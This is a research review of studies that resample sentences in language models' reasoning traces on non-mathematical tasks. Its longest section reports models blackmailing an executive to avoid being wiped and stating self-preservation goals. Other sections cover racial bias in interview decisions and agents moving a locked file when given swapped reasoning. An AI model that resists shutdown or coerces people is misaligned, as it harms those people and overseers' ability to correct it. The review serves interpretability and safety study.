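Almost all the evidence on plans, doubts and calculations comes from mathematics, where a problem has one correct answer and about a third of the sentences in a reasoning trace are calculations. A model deciding how to reply to an email, whom to interview or whether a defendant is guilty has little to calculate, and there may be no correct answer. Researchers have resampled reasoning traces on several such tasks. Plans stood out in one task, but only under a new measure, and recalled facts stood out in another. None of these studies gives a clear result for doubt.

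### Six kinds of sentence in a blackmail scenario

The most detailed study uses Macar and colleagues' scenario, in which a model considers blackmailing an executive. The model plays Alex, a company's email assistant, seven minutes before the company is due to wipe it. The emails show that only Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, can carry out the wipe, that he is having an affair, and that the chief executive cannot be reached.

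The team used four reasoning models: two Qwen models with 32 and 235 billion parameters, a Nemotron model built from Llama 3.1, and an updated version of R1. For each model, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 rollouts per sentence. GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the responses into six outcomes, ranging from explicit blackmail to whistleblowing to acceptance of the wipe.

The categories from mathematics did not suit these traces, so the team read more than 100 of them and drew up new ones:

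| Category | What the sentence does |
|---|---|
| Situation assessment | Recalls or sums up facts from the emails |
| Leverage identification | Picks out a weakness to exploit, such as the affair |
| Urgency and time | Stresses how little time is left |
| Self-preservation | States that the model must survive or prevent the wipe |
| Plan generation | Proposes or weighs a course of action |
| Action execution | Writes the email itself |

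Counterfactual importance was roughly the same for every sentence category. In mathematics, planning and uncertainty-management sentences ranked highest on the same measure, so that ranking did not carry over.

Macar and colleagues think the measure is flawed because it can miss an idea's influence. If a model drops the idea of threatening Kyle at one sentence, it may well return to that idea ten sentences later. Replacing the first mention then changes little, even if the idea leads to the blackmail.

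### Resilience and counterfactual++ importance

To deal with this, the team first measured how hard it is to remove an idea from a trace:

1. They resample from the target sentence and search the new text for the sentence most similar to it.
2. If the similarity is above a threshold, the idea has returned. They move to that sentence and resample from there.
3. They repeat this until no later sentence is similar enough, or until they reach a maximum number of rounds.

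A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds of resampling its content survives. Suppose resampling replaces "I could threaten to expose Kyle", but the model suggests the same threat eight sentences later. If the threat returns after a second resampling from that point but not after a third, the resilience is 2.

The stricter measure of influence, counterfactual++ importance, uses only rollouts in which the content never returns. If S is the original sentence at position i, and T_i, T_{i+1}, … are the sentences of the new rollout, then:

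counterfactual++ importance = D( p(A′ | T_j ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) )

Ordinary counterfactual importance requires only that the first new sentence, T_i, differs from S. The rest of the formula is unchanged.

Under this measure, plans had more influence than most other sentences. Macar and colleagues quote a plan to email Kyle and make it clear that his affair will come out. In slides from March 2026, they add that sentences identifying leverage also have higher resilience and importance.

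Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If there were two possible outcomes and half of the rollouts ended in blackmail, this would be a change of two to four percentage points in the blackmail rate.

### How much the stricter measure shows about plans

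Plans score high partly because of how the measure works. A model seldom sends a threat without first writing about it in its reasoning, so a rollout that never mentions the threat is very likely to end without one.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 70% of rollouts end in blackmail when a trace contains a certain plan to threaten Kyle. Another 100 rollouts start with a different sentence and turn out as follows:

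| | Blackmail | Another outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The threat returns later in the trace | 55 | 10 |
| The threat never returns | 5 | 30 |

Without the original sentence, 60% of rollouts still end in blackmail, so its counterfactual importance is only about 0.02 nats. The stricter measure uses only the bottom row, where 5 of 35 rollouts (14%) end in blackmail, and gives 0.67 nats, about 30 times as much. But the other 30 rollouts may have ended differently for reasons unrelated to the original sentence, with the threat missing because the model had already turned to something else.

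Resampling each time the threat returns should reduce this problem compared with discarding rollouts. But it still compares reasoning that may contain the plan with reasoning that may not, and blackmail more or less requires the plan. The same goes for considering leverage, because a model can't threaten to reveal an affair it never thinks about.

The self-preservation result is more informative, because a model could easily blackmail someone without writing that it wants to survive. Inserting statements about self-preservation into traces also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate, whether a person or the model wrote them. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements look more like justifications after the fact than causes of the blackmail.

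They also describe this as a null result, not as proof that self-preservation plays no part. The prompt mentions the wipe and includes an instruction to consider what it means for the model's ability to pursue its goals, so a motive could influence the decision even if no sentence states it.

The scores for self-preservation are also several times lower than the roughly 0.01 nats expected from sampling noise alone. Either the averages somehow cancel most of this noise, or nearly all the rollouts around these sentences ended the same way. In the second case, the sentences may come after the outcome is already settled.

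Resilience also has a weakness, because it depends on how much text follows a sentence. Suppose each later sentence has a 1% chance of passing the similarity threshold by coincidence. The chance of at least one false match is then 63% if 100 sentences follow, but 18% if 20 follow. Ideas from early in a trace will therefore seem harder to remove. The same is true of ideas that share words with the rest of the trace, and in this scenario many sentences mention Kyle, the affair or the wipe.

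Macar and colleagues developed the stricter measure because the ordinary one had given a uniform result. This was a reasonable way to address a real flaw, but planning stood out only with the second measure they tried. Applying the stricter measure to the MATH traces would show whether it changes the ranking there too.

### The missing category for doubt

The labelling scheme for the blackmail task has no category for uncertainty management, so the study tests only the part of the claim about planning. Remarks such as "Hmm" or "Not sure" would probably be labelled "other", the category for conversational filler. Doubts about a plan may be labelled as plans, since that category includes sentences that deliberate about a course of action.

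The plans also differ slightly from those in mathematics. A plan that emphasises survival counts as self-preservation, and the leverage label takes priority over the plan label. Strictly applied, that priority rule would make "threaten to expose the affair" leverage, but the team uses such a threat as its example of a plan. The boundary between plans and leverage, the two highest-scoring categories, is therefore unclear. The low score for self-preservation is more striking because that category includes some plans.

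The choice of traces also biases the results against finding that doubts matter. All 80 traces ended in blackmail, so if a doubt had led a model to decide against it, that trace would not be in the sample. Bogdan's team avoided this problem in mathematics by pairing each correct trace with an incorrect one. When Macar and colleagues inserted doubts that the models had written, the models chose blackmail less often, but that experiment doesn't show how doubts compare with other sentences.

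### Hints that work through many sentences

In a second study, Macar and colleagues looked for the sentences through which a misleading hint affects an answer. They gave multiple-choice questions from MMLU to the 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1, the same model as in the original experiments. Some prompts included a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer, which was wrong.

The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The team kept 40 questions for which:

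p(hinted answer | hint) − p(hinted answer | no hint) > 10%

For each question, they picked a trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then copied its reasoning into a prompt without the hint, starting with the first sentence alone, then the first two, and so on, and sampled 100 rollouts from each point. Because the model could no longer see the hint, any remaining effect had to come from the copied reasoning.

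The share of rollouts with the hinted answer rose as the copied text grew longer, usually gradually and without a jump at any one sentence. The team describes the same pattern in ten traces plotted separately, where jumps could not be hidden by averaging over the 40 questions. They call this "nudged reasoning", meaning that the hint slightly changes which facts the model recalls, how it presents them and whether it backtracks, and these changes add up.

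This pattern differs from the thought anchors in mathematics, where single sentences could redirect a trace. It also limits what a ranking of categories could show. If the share of hinted answers rises by 60 percentage points over 30 sentences, each sentence adds 2 points on average, which is far too little to detect with 100 rollouts.

However, the team deliberately left out traces that mentioned the hint, which may have removed some pivots. A sentence such as "the professor thinks it's B" would be an obvious place for a jump.

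Doubt may still have played a part, because the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. The hint could work partly by preventing doubts that would have led the model away from the wrong answer. Resampling the sentences of a finished trace can't measure this directly, because the missing doubts aren't there to replace. Alternatively, the hint might make the model surer of its answer, and the drop in "Wait" would be only a symptom of that. Adding the model's own doubts to the hinted traces would help separate the two explanations.

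A hint can also determine the answer before the reasoning begins, as the expert's opinion often did in Du and colleagues' experiment with forum posts. Either way, the model can reach its answer without a pivotal sentence that plans or expresses doubt.

### Decisions about job applicants

Macar and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview applicants for a mid-level IT job. They chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, averaging 46.3% in favour of an interview. Each résumé appeared under four names, typical of a Black woman, a Black man, a White woman and a White man.

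Instead of resampling a few traces heavily, the team generated 500 traces for each résumé and name, 16,000 in total, and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped the sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters with similar meanings. The effect of a cluster C is the average change in the probability of a "yes" when the model writes one of its sentences:

effect(C) = average over s_i in C of [ p(yes | text up to s_i) − p(yes | text before s_i) ]

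This is the advantage for a "yes", averaged over similar sentences from many traces. The published results give the five most positive and five most negative clusters for each résumé. They include these examples:

| Sentence | Change in the probability of an interview (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "But the question is whether he should be interviewed." | +1.2 to +7.5, eight résumés |
| "His experience includes managing migrations, vendors, and technical projects." | +3.7 |
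| "So maybe he's overqualified." | +1.0 to +1.3, four résumés |
| "Hmm." | −0.7 and −1.4, two résumés |
| "Wait, Director is usually a higher-level position." | −1.8 |
| "So maybe he's too senior." | −2.7 |
| "He's bilingual in English and Spanish." | −5.9 |
| "The candidate is John Smith." | −2.6 to +1.5, five résumés |

(The first row includes one résumé where the sentence lacks the "But".)

The most consistent effect occurs when the model writes that the question is whether to interview the applicant. It then becomes more likely to say yes, probably because an interview requires a lower standard than a job offer. Some version of this remark is among the five most positive clusters for all eight résumés and ranks first or joint first for six.

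Such a remark would probably count as problem setup in the categories used for mathematics, where problem setup also had moderately high importance. Like a plan, the remark sets the standard for what follows, but it doesn't choose a next step.

Facts about the applicant also have large effects in both directions. Oddly, mentioning a second language lowers the chance of an interview, and the team found that details unrelated to the job often lowered it too.

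The table shows little sign that doubt has a special influence. The sentences with "Hmm" and "Wait" have no larger effects than "The candidate is John Smith", which is irrelevant to whether to interview him. The effect of that sentence also suggests how noisy the figures are. For one résumé, two almost identical sentences listing the applicant's skills have effects of +3.7 and −1.9.

The averages could also hide the influence of sentences that express doubt. If "Hmm" raised the probability by 10 points in half of its uses and lowered it by 10 in the other half, its average effect would be zero. KL divergence would not cancel out in this way. A sentence about managing large projects probably shifts the probability in the same direction most of the time, so a signed average measures the influence of facts better than that of doubts.

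The applicant's name affected the decision partly by changing which sentences the model wrote. Macar and colleagues compared résumés with names typical of Black women and White men. Differences between the two groups in how often a sentence cluster appeared were weakly correlated with the cluster's effect on the decision (r = 0.25), in the direction of the bias in the decisions. In a regression, the presence or absence of sentence clusters accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's total effect. That share may be too high because it can include sentences that only report a decision. For example, "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99% of the time but had hardly any causal effect.

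### Legal verdicts

A small replication outside mathematics found a different ranking. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, in *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, adapted the original resampling code to criminal cases during a five-day course project. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 92 cases with ambiguous evidence. The team chose the 18 on which the model reached each verdict in at least three of ten attempts, then resampled traces from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

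The sentences that most influenced the verdict generally stated recalled facts rather than plans or doubts. JeaniceK and colleagues suggest that mathematics requires planning a sequence of steps, whereas reaching a verdict requires combining many facts.

This explanation fits the results on résumés. In a mathematics problem, the chosen method usually largely determines which facts the model recalls. In a criminal case with evidence on both sides, the model can mention the drug scales or the defendant's explanation for them, and that choice can change the verdict. Recalled facts can therefore have some of the influence on the verdict that plans have on the answer in mathematics.

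The evidence is thin, though. The model wrote many fact-retrieval sentences in these cases, so they could dominate a list of influential sentences just by being common. To settle this, the team would need to compare the average influence of each category, as Bogdan's team did. A check with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model covered only five cases with ten rollouts.

Forcing the 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model to give a verdict partway through its reasoning shows that different facts can shift the verdict in opposite directions. In one case, police find 47 grams of cocaine in a man's flat, and anything above 28 grams creates a presumption that he meant to sell it. After a sentence about the quantity and the equipment in the flat, the model strongly favoured "guilty". After the next sentence, which mentioned that he used the scales for a diet, it returned to near neutral. In some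 cases, the favoured verdict changed late in the trace.

Other parts of the original study carried over better. JeaniceK and colleagues found receiver heads in the distilled Llama model, mostly in layers 19 to 31, with attention patterns like those in mathematics. Average attention correlated weakly with a sentence's influence on the verdict (r = 0.23). The small overlap between the team's measures largely agrees with *Thought Anchors*, where correlations were mostly around 0.2, although the team describes those correlations as high.

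### Logic with false premises

*Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* examines reasoning from premises that conflict with what a model knows. Across eleven models and six sets of problems, accuracy was 72% when the conclusion agreed with common knowledge and 58% when it didn't. In the Flag & Reason (FaR) method, the model first answers a separate question about whether a statement is factually believable, then solves the problem. This reduced the gap from 14 points to 7. Putting both requests into a single prompt brought no improvement.

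The reported shift of influence from facts and doubts to plans and calculations would be good evidence that the ranking depends on the prompt as well as the task. But it comes from the paper's main text, and the appendix that describes the analysis gives a different ranking:

| | Most influential without FaR | Most influential with FaR |
|---|---|---|
| Main text | Fact retrieval, uncertainty management | Plan generation, active computation |
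| Appendix | Plan generation, fact retrieval, then uncertainty management | Plan generation, active computation, "thinking" |

According to the appendix, planning sentences were among the most influential throughout, and influence shifted from statements of fact and expressions of uncertainty to calculations. In both accounts, statements of fact and expressions of uncertainty lost influence.

However, the scores measure a sentence's influence on later sentences, not on the answer. Like the links that Bogdan's team traced between sentences, they show how much more often a later sentence appears when an earlier one is kept. A fact that the model later restates can therefore score highly even if the answer never changes. Bogdan's team also filtered out repeats of the original sentence, but this comparison includes them, which lowers the scores of sentences that the model nearly always writes.

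The categories have also changed. Uncertainty management now includes statements about conflicts with known facts, which these problems are designed to produce, and active computation now includes logical deductions. Responses average 17.9 sentences, compared with 144 in the mathematics traces, so the model has less room to abandon one approach and start another.

An example shows how uncertain the labels are. The premises of one problem are that if all cars are vehicles, then all aircraft are planes, and that some aircraft are not planes. The question is whether any cars are not vehicles. The logical answer is yes, because the second part of the conditional is false, so the first must be too. The 8-billion-parameter distilled Llama model answered no, but it answered yes when "cars" and "vehicles" were swapped, which left the logic unchanged.

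In the trace that ended in "no", one of the three most influential sentences has the label "plan generation". It states that the contradiction does not disprove the conditional but shows that its condition is not met. This is a deduction that almost gives the correct answer, and it does not say what to do next. If many sentences with this label in these traces are like this one, the high score for planning mostly reflects something other than the kind of plans that Bogdan's team studied.

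### Code, science questions and agents

No published study appears to compare the influence of plans, doubts, calculations and facts on code or science questions. The blackmail scenario is the closest to such a comparison for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. Other experiments show that reasoning matters on these tasks, but they do not separate the reasoning sentences by function.

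*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) tested six reasoning models on code by shortening traces that had led to working programs. Removing 10% to 30% of the steps often made no difference on standard tasks but greatly reduced success on hard ones. This fits Du and colleagues' finding in mathematics that harder problems have more consequential steps. In the same study, 21 people rated the traces for 600 tasks on efficiency, logical consistency and completeness, but did not assess the influence of each kind of step.

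Ballon and colleagues forced answers to the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and to the broader MMLU-Pro. Bachmann and colleagues applied their measure of a trace's changing odds to GPQA Diamond and a set of programming problems. Neither study ranks reasoning steps by function.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) gives strong evidence that an agent's actions can depend on its written reasoning. The agents read a log showing whether a file was locked and had to decide whether to move it. Each log had a matching version with the opposite lock state. The agents never moved a locked file when they used their own reasoning. When the researchers supplied the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104, about as often as they moved a file that really was unlocked (45 and 41 pairs). However, the swap replaces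 all the reasoning, so the sentence that recalls the state of the lock may be the only one that matters.

*ToolAnchor* (2026) looks for pivotal points in the work of agents that use tools. A teacher model reads a failed run and picks the round where "a strategic pivot or a logical correction" would have done most to produce the right answer. These changes are close to plans and doubts, but the instructions are based on the assumption that such changes are what matters, so the teacher's choices aren't evidence for that assumption. In Du and colleagues' tests, untrained judges that only read the text were also poor at finding pivotal steps.

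In the abstract of a later revision of *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues report that domains differ in how sequential or diffuse the reasoning is. In sequential reasoning, each sentence depends mainly on the ones just before it, whereas in diffuse reasoning the dependencies are spread across the trace. This difference doesn't establish which kinds of sentences have the most influence, because two domains could differ in this way while planning and uncertainty-management sentences were the most influential in both, or in neither.
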